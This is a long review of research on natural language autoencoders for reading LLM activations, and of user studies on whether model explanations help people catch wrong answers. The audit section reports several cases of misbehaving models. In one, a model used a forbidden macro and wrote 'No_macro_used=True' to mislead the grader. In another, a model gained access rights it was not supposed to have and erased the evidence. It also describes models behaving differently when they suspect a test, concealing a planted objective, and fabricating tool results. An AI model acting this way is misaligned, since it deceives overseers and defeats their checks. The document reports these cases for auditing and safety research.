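In May 2026 Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method whose output is ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an NLA as a pair of models that both start as copies of the model under study.

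One of them, the verbaliser, receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation. The activation itself goes into the prompt where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages. The other model, the reconstructor, reads those passages and tries to produce the original activation, which it never sees. If V is the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and z the description, training minimises the average squared error

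L = E ‖h − R(z)‖², with z written by V from h.

At each step, the training program adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error. It also rewards the verbaliser for the descriptions that led to the best reconstructions.

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Someone who ignored the description and always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the squared error is 30% of what it would be from guessing the average. It doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the description are true, because the score compares lists of numbers and never checks a sentence.

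The formula doesn't require the description to be in English either. In some early experiments, the verbaliser's text became garbled while the score went up. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They also penalised the verbaliser for moving far from the style of those summaries. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it also builds Claude's guesses into them from the start.

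The normal-looking English could still have contained a code shared by the two models. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor evidently relied mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

### Steering a model with an edited description

A readable description might have nothing to do with what the model does next. To check this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended in "rabbit". The NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit at the end of the first line, before the model began the second.

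The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and took the difference,

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description),

and added a scaled version of Δ to the model's activation at the end of the first line. This worked about half the time, with the second line ending in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

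The experiment supports the claim that the model planned its rhyme early, but adding numbers associated with "mouse" might make a model write about mice whatever it had been planning. A second experiment avoids this problem by editing the descriptions without mentioning any number the model could repeat. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a prompt containing a line of code that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for a random odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers brought a penalty, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions, it gave odd numbers much more often.

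This second result is fragile, since small changes to the prompt changed the model's behaviour and the researchers had trouble reproducing the result through Anthropic's public service. Šekrst and Geld agree that the altered state affected the choice, but say the state could be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, rather than a belief about rewards. This distinction matters a great deal to a developer who wants to say what a model believed, but little to a user who wants to know what caused an answer.

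### Audits before release

Anthropic uses NLAs when it examines new models before release. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA descriptions had mentioned Russian long before the reply began. These mentions started before the word "vodka" in the user's prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced that word with "champagne".

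Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is one of the strongest results for NLAs because the confirmation came from the training data, independently of the method.

People might have thought of the cause without an NLA. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described the behaviour to two older Claude models whose training had ended before the NLA paper came out. Opus 4.1 named the faulty data among its first three guesses in all ten attempts, and Opus 4.5 did so in six of ten. On three other cases from the NLA paper, each model named the cause among its first three guesses in at least eight of ten attempts.

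In one of those cases, a calculation tool was rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that components for "ends with 91" were active while the model read the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend working in this order, using the NLA to find a possible explanation and then checking it with a more resource-intensive method.

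Auditors often lack such a check when they suspect deception. Claude Mythos Preview was told to do a task without macros, which are stored sets of commands. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" in its program. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, but the model's own text contained no such reasoning. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports a similar case from the same model's audit. The model had gained access rights it wasn't supposed to have and then removed the evidence, and the descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. In both cases the descriptions fit behaviour that was already suspicious, but they don't prove the motive.

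Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may behave differently with real users. The researchers used an NLA to produce descriptions for 50 tokens in each response, and counted the response if any description referred to a test. The share of responses counted exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said it suspected a test. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The figure for real conversations was below 1%.

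A response counts if any one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, so even rare false alarms can inflate the measure. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of responses would count by mistake (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). The low figure for real conversations suggests that errors were rarer than that, at least on ordinary text. The measure also moved in the expected direction when the researchers steered the model towards or away from suspicion, and it fell or stayed the same when they made the test prompts more realistic. But it can also miss suspicion. On a test of whether the model would use blackmail, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test.

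Šekrst and Geld object that all of these results would look the same if the model had detected only that a prompt was artificial, and not that it was a test. This objection is hard to answer because nobody can directly observe the model's supposed belief that it is being tested. Either state could affect how the model behaves, so the results are still a reason to doubt that good behaviour on an artificial test will carry over to a clinic.

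### False details and correct themes

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 produced a description that identified the subject correctly but said the text referred to *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a source the passage didn't mention. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check many claims from these descriptions against the original texts, claims about broad themes were correct more often than claims about names and quotations. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

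An NLA's training helps explain this pattern. The researchers deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, it worsened most when they deleted a true claim, less when they deleted a false claim on the right subject, and least when they deleted an unrelated one. A wrong detail about Korean history evidently still helps the reconstructor approximate the right activation, so training does little to discourage such errors. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The verbaliser is also a complete language model, so it can fill in what a text of that kind usually contains.

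All of these checks cover claims about the input, which a user can compare with the text. A user is more likely to want to know what the model was doing with the input, but has nothing to compare those claims with. Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description that reads, in effect, "this state is active on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the state from the part about "sorry" alone, in which case the part about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score.

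Their argument shows that a good reconstruction is not evidence for such a claim, though the claim may be true and have other support. Changing the reward doesn't easily fix the problem. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that rewarding a verbaliser for claims grounded in the activation raised the score only by changing which sentences the measure counted.

Bazzani and Mossing had more success with claims about the input. In a short final phase of training, they used a language model as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't check them, so the improvement may not extend to those claims.

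### Finding a planted objective

When there is no known answer to check an explanation against, researchers can train one into a model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a secret aim and asked others to find it. They trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the automatic graders that developers use in training. The study listed 52 preferences that all such graders supposedly share, including preferences for recipes with chocolate and against advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this.

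Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three of them found the hidden objective. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. Some of their work used sparse autoencoders, but the successful teams also searched the training data and studied the model's behaviour, so the result doesn't show how much any one tool helped.

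Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 with AI agents as the auditors. Each agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, questioned the model, used its tools and wrote a report. An agent won only if its report established that the model knew of these preferences as a documented flaw in reward models, so finding the preference for chocolate was not enough.

| What the agent could search | Result |
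|---|---|
| No training data | 12% to 15% of agents with an NLA won, against less than 3% without one |
| All the training data | NLAs raised the win rate, and sparse autoencoders did not help |
| Only the early training data, which contained the fictional study | Searching the data worked well, and NLAs added nothing |

In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and applied the NLA to the response. The NLA's descriptions then referred to known biases of reward models. The sparse autoencoders had components for individual habits, such as including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. This may be partly because they had been trained only on general text. In earlier work, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder that had been trained on the fictional documents.

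Neither tool's training text included the fictional study, but the NLA started as a copy of the planted model, so it already contained information about the study. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that such tools often report information stored in the tool rather than in the studied model. This does little harm in an audit for hidden knowledge, because a copy of the model is a reasonable place to look for it. It would be a serious problem when explaining a single answer, because the description might include information the model has but didn't use.

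Even with an NLA, at least 85% of the agents without training data failed. The researchers had placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had located the relevant concept. NLAs at a later layer produced text about some of the model's habits but never about reward models, and an auditor facing an unknown problem wouldn't know which layer to choose. These win rates don't show that NLAs help people, because all the auditors were AI agents. Their results can't be compared with the human teams' success rate of three out of four, because the two groups had different tools and working conditions.

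Other researchers have tested NLAs on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the NLAs' descriptions for twelve such models contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though the NLAs had been trained on the original models, not the secretive versions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues at the University of Southern Denmark applied NLAs to the difference between each secretive model's activations and the original's, and recovered the word for most of the models. These results support Anthropic's claim that NLAs can reveal information a model doesn't state.

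### Explaining ordinary behaviour

A secret word is conspicuous because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. Users mostly want explanations of ordinary answers, where the cause is usually harder to spot because it is one of many possible causes in the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues built a set of such cases from real conversations. In one, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained a piece of code containing the function randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the two inputs caused the mistake. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" without changing the calculation, the model made it in only 1 of 30 responses.

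The researchers then gave a language model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs this predictor could also use an NLA or a sparse autoencoder on Gemma's activations. The table gives the chance that the predictor rated an edit that changed the behaviour above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1.

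| Predictor | Conversation only | With an NLA | With a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

Neither tool helped any of the three predictors, and both made Gemini's predictions worse. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but the predictor saw a description stating that the feature caused the behaviour for only 3 of 479 edits that worked. In the heart case, a description might mention a cardiology clinic and a likely diagnosis of heart disease, but the doctor still wouldn't know whether the heading had led to the diagnosis.

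Some descriptions suggested the wrong cause. A user asked about the goals that people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't named. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading them, the predictor lowered from 0.56 to 0.32 its estimate of the probability that changing the default would matter.

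This negative result is more credible because three of the four researchers work at Anthropic and helped create NLAs. Its main limitation is that the predictors could only read activations, not change them. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out changes because anyone who can edit the prompt can find the answer directly. A doctor with a question about the heading should also edit the prompt to answer it. The tools matter most when editing the prompt can't settle the question, such as whether a model has an unspoken suspicion that it is being tested. Failure on checkable cases doesn't prove that the tools also fail here, but it is a reason to trust them less.

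Bazzani and Mossing found something similar with hints. They showed a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 questions with the right option marked, and then one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge used the NLA's description to decide whether the mark had caused the error. None of the researchers' improvements to the NLA changed the results of this test much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. That is plausible, because an activation records what the model computed for one input, and identifying a cause requires comparing it with other inputs.

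Their other results are further reason not to measure quality by reconstruction. After the first 100 rounds of training, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about how the model had solved mathematics problems.

One of their tests is closer to what users need. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to look something up with a broken tool and kept the cases in which it invented a result without disclosing that it had. Some of the NLA's descriptions at the invented passage contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of the descriptions from honest transcripts gave a similar signal. If this holds for larger models, such descriptions could warn a user that a reference or a test result is made up. But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use the test to compare versions of their NLA.

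### How much of a model these tools can describe

An NLA normally reads one layer at one token and writes about 500 tokens to describe it. Covering every token of a 10,000-token conversation at that layer would take about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover longer conversations this way. Averaging the activations over a stretch of text reduces the number of descriptions needed. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging helped reveal an invented passage but made it harder to find a secret word, which showed up mainly at one position. A verbaliser may also be unable to put some information into words, such as a hidden trigger that a model responds to but can't report.

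Sparse autoencoders take little enough computation to run on far more text, but they have often been less useful than simpler tools. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. A simple linear classifier did better than one that used the components of a sparse autoencoder, especially on requests unlike those in its training data. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders as a result. Later that year, Nanda and colleagues described the team's wider turn away from reverse-engineering and proposed choosing methods by how well they perform on a concrete problem. A linear classifier may be the right choice for catching harmful requests, although it doesn't tell a user why the model answered as it did.

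The case for reading activations has grown stronger, even as the ambition to describe everything in a model has faded. Lindsey's December 2026 update attributes Anthropic's change of priorities partly to the decline of written reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that the traces of GPT-6 Astra are less monitorable than those of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team now concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't write about and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. One of its newer tools, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. It needs only one fixed linear calculation per layer, so it should take much less compute than an NLA. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that an improved version finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but they call this work preliminary.

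Some researchers still expect to understand most of a model. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from an old image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that made sense. Cammarata reports that in a model with the same size and training data but ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He also believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

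If Cammarata is right, researchers could study neurons directly, without a sparse autoencoder. But he calls this a working hypothesis, and the figure of 99% to 100% comes from an image model. A neuron's label, like a component's, can also be wrong because it names something that merely tends to occur alongside what the neuron responds to. Even if every neuron were labeled correctly, someone would still have to work out how thousands of them combined to produce "Yes, probably".

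## Experiments in which people judge a model's answers with and without explanations

An explanation may help people notice a model's wrong answers even if it misreports what the model did, and an accurate explanation may not help. To test whether explanations help, researchers show people a model's answers, some of them wrong, with and without explanations, and record which ones they accept. Appropriate reliance means accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones, and overreliance means accepting wrong ones.

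### What a good experiment needs

Suppose researchers show people answers like "Yes, probably" about patients whose test results the researchers already know. Let R be the share of right answers that people accept, W the share of wrong answers that they accept, and w the share of all the answers that are wrong. Then

accuracy = (1 − w) × R + w × (1 − W).

Researchers have to report R, the share of right answers people accept, separately from W, the share of wrong answers they accept, because an explanation can raise R just by making people accept more answers, right or wrong. Someone who accepts every answer has an R and a W of 100%. The gap R − W measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. It is zero for anyone who accepts everything, accepts nothing or guesses, and 100 points for perfect judgment.

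The share of wrong answers also has to be known and fairly large. If a model is right 95% of the time, about two-thirds of people who judge eight of its answers will see no wrong ones (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Many researchers therefore make half the answers wrong, but people's accuracy in such a test doesn't predict their accuracy with a better model.

Participants should be unable to check the answers for themselves. A cardiologist judging answers about cardiology could ignore the model's explanations and use her own knowledge, so her score would mostly measure how much cardiology she knows. But participants need enough background to follow the explanations. They also need a reason to try, such as payment for each correct judgment.

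Users can also send a wrong answer back with comments, which a count of acceptances doesn't capture. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment that also measures the share of wrong first answers that a user's feedback corrected.

### Traces, summaries and two-sided arguments

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) met most of these conditions. The researchers recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Each person judged eight answers by DeepSeek's R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

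The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation or a two-sided one. Another model wrote the one-sided explanation after being told to explain why the answer was correct. For the two-sided explanation, the same model listed reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not be.

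| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (R) | Wrong answers accepted (W) | Gap in points | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

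The last column is the researchers' own measure, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted).

Palod and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative" and that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, and this gap was larger in every group that saw an explanation than in the group that saw none. It was as large with traces as with two-sided arguments. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who read traces accepted right answers more often and wrong ones about as often. Those who read summaries or two-sided arguments accepted right answers more often and wrong ones less often.

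The paper also reports that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but false trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. The researchers attribute this to that group's limited knowledge of the subjects, but that can't be the whole reason, because the other groups came from the same pool and knew no more.

The warning about one-sided explanations has slightly more support. People shown these explanations accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, the most of any group, compared with 54.2% for people shown the answer alone. People shown two-sided arguments accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same as with no explanation, compared with 64.5% for traces. Someone who loses much more by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one might therefore prefer two-sided arguments.

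But the arguments against an answer can be weak evidence. One problem asked for the value of an integral, and R1 correctly chose π²/4 − 2. The argument against this answer was that a sign error in one step would give π²/4 + 2. This shows a reader how such a calculation could go wrong but doesn't help them tell whether this one did.

### Whether the differences could be chance

These differences might be due to chance because the groups were small. The percentages imply that the answer-only and two-sided groups each had 24 people, not 25, so each group judged 96 wrong answers. The answer-only group accepted 52 of them and the two-sided group accepted 45, and this difference of seven judgments is the main evidence that two-sided arguments protect people from errors.

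A rough test compares the gap in one group with the gap in another. If p is an acceptance rate and n the number of answers behind it, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( Σ p(1 − p)/n ),

summed over the four rates involved. For traces compared with the answer alone, the gaps differ by 14.8 points and the standard error is 9.7 points, a ratio of about 1.5. By the usual convention, researchers treat a difference as real when the ratio is about 2 or more. None of the four explanations reaches that, and combining all four groups still gives only about 1.5.

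People who read the trace accepted right answers more often than the answer-only group did, and this difference passes the test, with a ratio of 2.2. But it is one of eight such comparisons with the answer-only group, and one of them could easily pass by chance. The ratios are also only approximate, because the test treats all the judgments as independent when in fact each person made eight of them and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone.

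The figures suggest, but don't establish, that explanations help people judge, which is roughly the opposite of the paper's message. Researchers would need more than 80 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of this size.

Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they could solve the problem. On problems they said they couldn't solve, accuracy was 58.9% with traces, 56.7% with two-sided arguments and 46.7% with the answer alone. On problems they said they could solve at once, the answer-only group did best, at 80.0%, compared with 63.6% for traces. If this pattern is real, explanations help people with problems they can't solve themselves but distract them when they already know how to find the answer. However, each figure comes from only part of an already small group.

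### Sources and contradictions

A larger experiment found clearer effects. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues published their hypotheses and methods in advance, then tested 308 American adults on yes/no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each person saw eight responses from a fictional model called Theta, half of them wrong. Responses came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants received a flat fee, so they had less reason to be careful than those in the exam study.

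| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (R) | Wrong answers accepted (W) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 |

Two of the gaps are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more likely. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The gap between the two rates improved slightly with explanations, as it did in the exam study, but Kim and colleagues list no significant effect of explanations on it.

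When answers came with only links to sources, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When an explanation accompanied the links, people accepted 76.9% of wrong answers, up from 68.2% with links alone.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Careful readers are more likely to click, which may explain part of the difference. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Made-up references could have the opposite effect if people take the mere presence of a link as a good sign, as some participants said they did.

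People also accepted wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7% of the time) than when they were consistent (83.3%). One contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its figures were 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and these arose by accident, so something else about those questions could account for part of the difference. Still, an explanation can evidently help readers catch an error when it contains something they can check without outside knowledge.

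In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied a task where the evidence was always available. Participants checked details that a model had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked most relevant, and a third had a model's explanation of why the detail was correct.

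People worked faster with the paragraphs than with the full article, with similar accuracy. The explanations were also quick to use, but people who read them accepted more answers and detected fewer errors. Preliminary evidence suggested that this problem was worse for complex details, such as an article's main finding, than for simple ones.

In all three experiments, the researchers told a model to argue for an answer even when that answer was wrong. Ordinary users rarely do that, so the explanations may have been more misleading than usual. But Kim and colleagues report that their explanations were similar to what the model wrote when they simply asked it the question. A user who asks an assistant to explain a wrong answer it has already given also puts it in much the same position.

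### Convincing errors and hearing both sides

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had already shown the trade-off between one-sided and two-sided explanations. In its experiment, people decided whether claims such as "The Bee Gees went on tour eleven times" were true. There were five groups of 16 people, and each person judged 20 claims. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, was right about 78% of the claims.

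| Shown with the claim | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was right | People's accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 10 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 33 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 29 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 |

The gap here is the difference between how often people reached the same verdict as ChatGPT when it was right and when it was wrong. With a wrong explanation, people did worse than chance. Those who recognized that an explanation was wrong usually noticed that it contradicted itself. People took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half minutes with the passages, and their overall accuracy was almost the same (74% and 73%).

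When people saw arguments for both sides instead of the ordinary explanation, their accuracy was 21 percentage points higher when ChatGPT was wrong and 14 points lower when it was right. Two-sided arguments therefore improve overall accuracy only if the model is wrong in more than 14/(14 + 21) = 40% of cases. ChatGPT was wrong in 22%, so people would have been more accurate overall with the ordinary explanation.

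That calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If accepting a wrong answer did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold would fall to 14/(14 + 210), or about 6%. These thresholds are very rough because they come from groups of 16, but they show why no single format can be best for every use. A two-sided explanation makes more sense for a decision about surgery than for a quiz, even if the same model answers both.

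Another way to avoid a one-sided presentation is to show the model's two most likely answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), this raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. On questions the model had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The paper treats the difference as a sign of overreliance. Since people's accuracy didn't fall on the questions the model got wrong, it might be more accurate to say that seeing the two answers helped mostly when the model was already right.

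### Longer explanations

A long explanation gives a reader more to check, but it can also make an answer look better supported. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) separated these effects in experiments with 301 people. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each was right.

The researchers scored the estimates in two ways. The first was calibration. They sorted the estimates into bins and compared the average estimate in each bin with the share of those answers that were right:

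ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |average estimate in B_m − share right in B_m|

Here B_m is one bin, |B_m| is the number of answers in it, and N is the total number of answers. The second score was discrimination, the chance that a person gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. If a model is right 60% of the time, someone who always says "60%" is perfectly calibrated, but their estimates don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

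People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60 for discrimination, which measures how well they could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The models' own computed probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were doubtful, and the explanations didn't convey most of it.

In a second round, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. With GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the briefest responses were single sentences such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in the answers when the responses were longer. Their discrimination, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured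 no real difference.

People responded to phrases such as "I am not sure". When the researchers looked only at responses in which such wording happened to match the model's computed confidence, both calibration and discrimination were better. A developer could deliberately match the two with little extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities.

Better estimates didn't lead to better answers. On multiple-choice questions, people kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's answer to the same questions had been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone who has no better one, though a doctor could order another test.

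### People with knowledge of their own

Overreliance is the main danger for some users, but not all. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in real competitions. Each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then decided what to submit. Recording the first answer let the researchers see what the AI had changed.

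Over 1,440 decisions, teams missed a correct AI answer in 3.9% of cases and gave up their own correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. They did worst when one agent agreed with their mistake and the other gave the right answer, which they failed to take 64.5% of the time.

Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. But explanations were not assigned to teams at random, and the agents that cited clues may simply have been better agents. Gor and colleagues also found that the features people trusted, such as quotations, differed from those that predicted a correct answer, such as coherent reasoning. Adding quotations could therefore make an agent more convincing without making it more reliable.

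### Trust, felt helpfulness and judgment

In many evaluations of explanations, people only rate whether they trust the model or find the explanation helpful. These ratings are easy to collect, but they often don't match how well people judge the answers.

In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters getting headline suggestions from an AI. Some suggestions came with deliberately false explanations written by the model. People trusted these responses as much as the others when rating them one at a time, but ranked them lower when comparing them side by side. Users normally see one response at a time, so the first result is closer to real use.

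That experiment shows that readers can miss a deliberate falsehood, but it doesn't test whether they can recognise a faithful explanation. The researchers assumed that the ordinary explanations reflected the model's reasoning, which may not be true. Headlines also have no right answer, so nobody could check whether people's trust had led them to a wrong one.

Kim and colleagues used questions with right answers, so they could check whether people rated explanations of right answers more highly than explanations of wrong ones. On a seven-point scale, people gave explanations almost the same score for how well they justified right answers (5.52) and wrong ones (5.51). Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When a wrong answer came with neither an explanation nor sources, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask one, compared with 27.6% when it came with an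 explanation.

Ratings of helpfulness are also misleading about whether an explanation shows how a model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. A different model had written the one-sided explanations after R1 answered, so they could not be a record of how R1 had worked, whereas the traces were at least text that R1 had written before it answered.

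When people called a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Participants gave this rating after judging the answer, and someone who has just rejected an answer is likely to call the reasoning behind it unhelpful, so these figures don't establish that a helpful-looking trace makes people less critical. For two-sided arguments, accuracy was higher when people rated the arguments helpful (64.0%) than when they did not (50.9%).

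People's preferences between formats are also a poor guide to which formats help them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people saw the same solutions in six formats, some with planted errors. They preferred formats that began with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in a plain step-by-step trace. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong more often, and they reported high trust but little willingness to check. The comparison is slightly uneven because the factual questions had planted errors in only two of the formats.

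Higher stated trust doesn't always mean that a model is more truthful. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, who each discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for or against it. People whose model argued for the theory rated the model as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those whose model argued against it. The result doesn't measure overreliance, because the participants started out undecided about the theory and weren't judging individual answers.

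People's impressions of a system's accuracy can also change when the system doesn't. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) kept the accuracy of their simulated systems constant. People who reviewed an image-recognition system thought it was getting worse, while people who reviewed a text classifier thought it was getting better.

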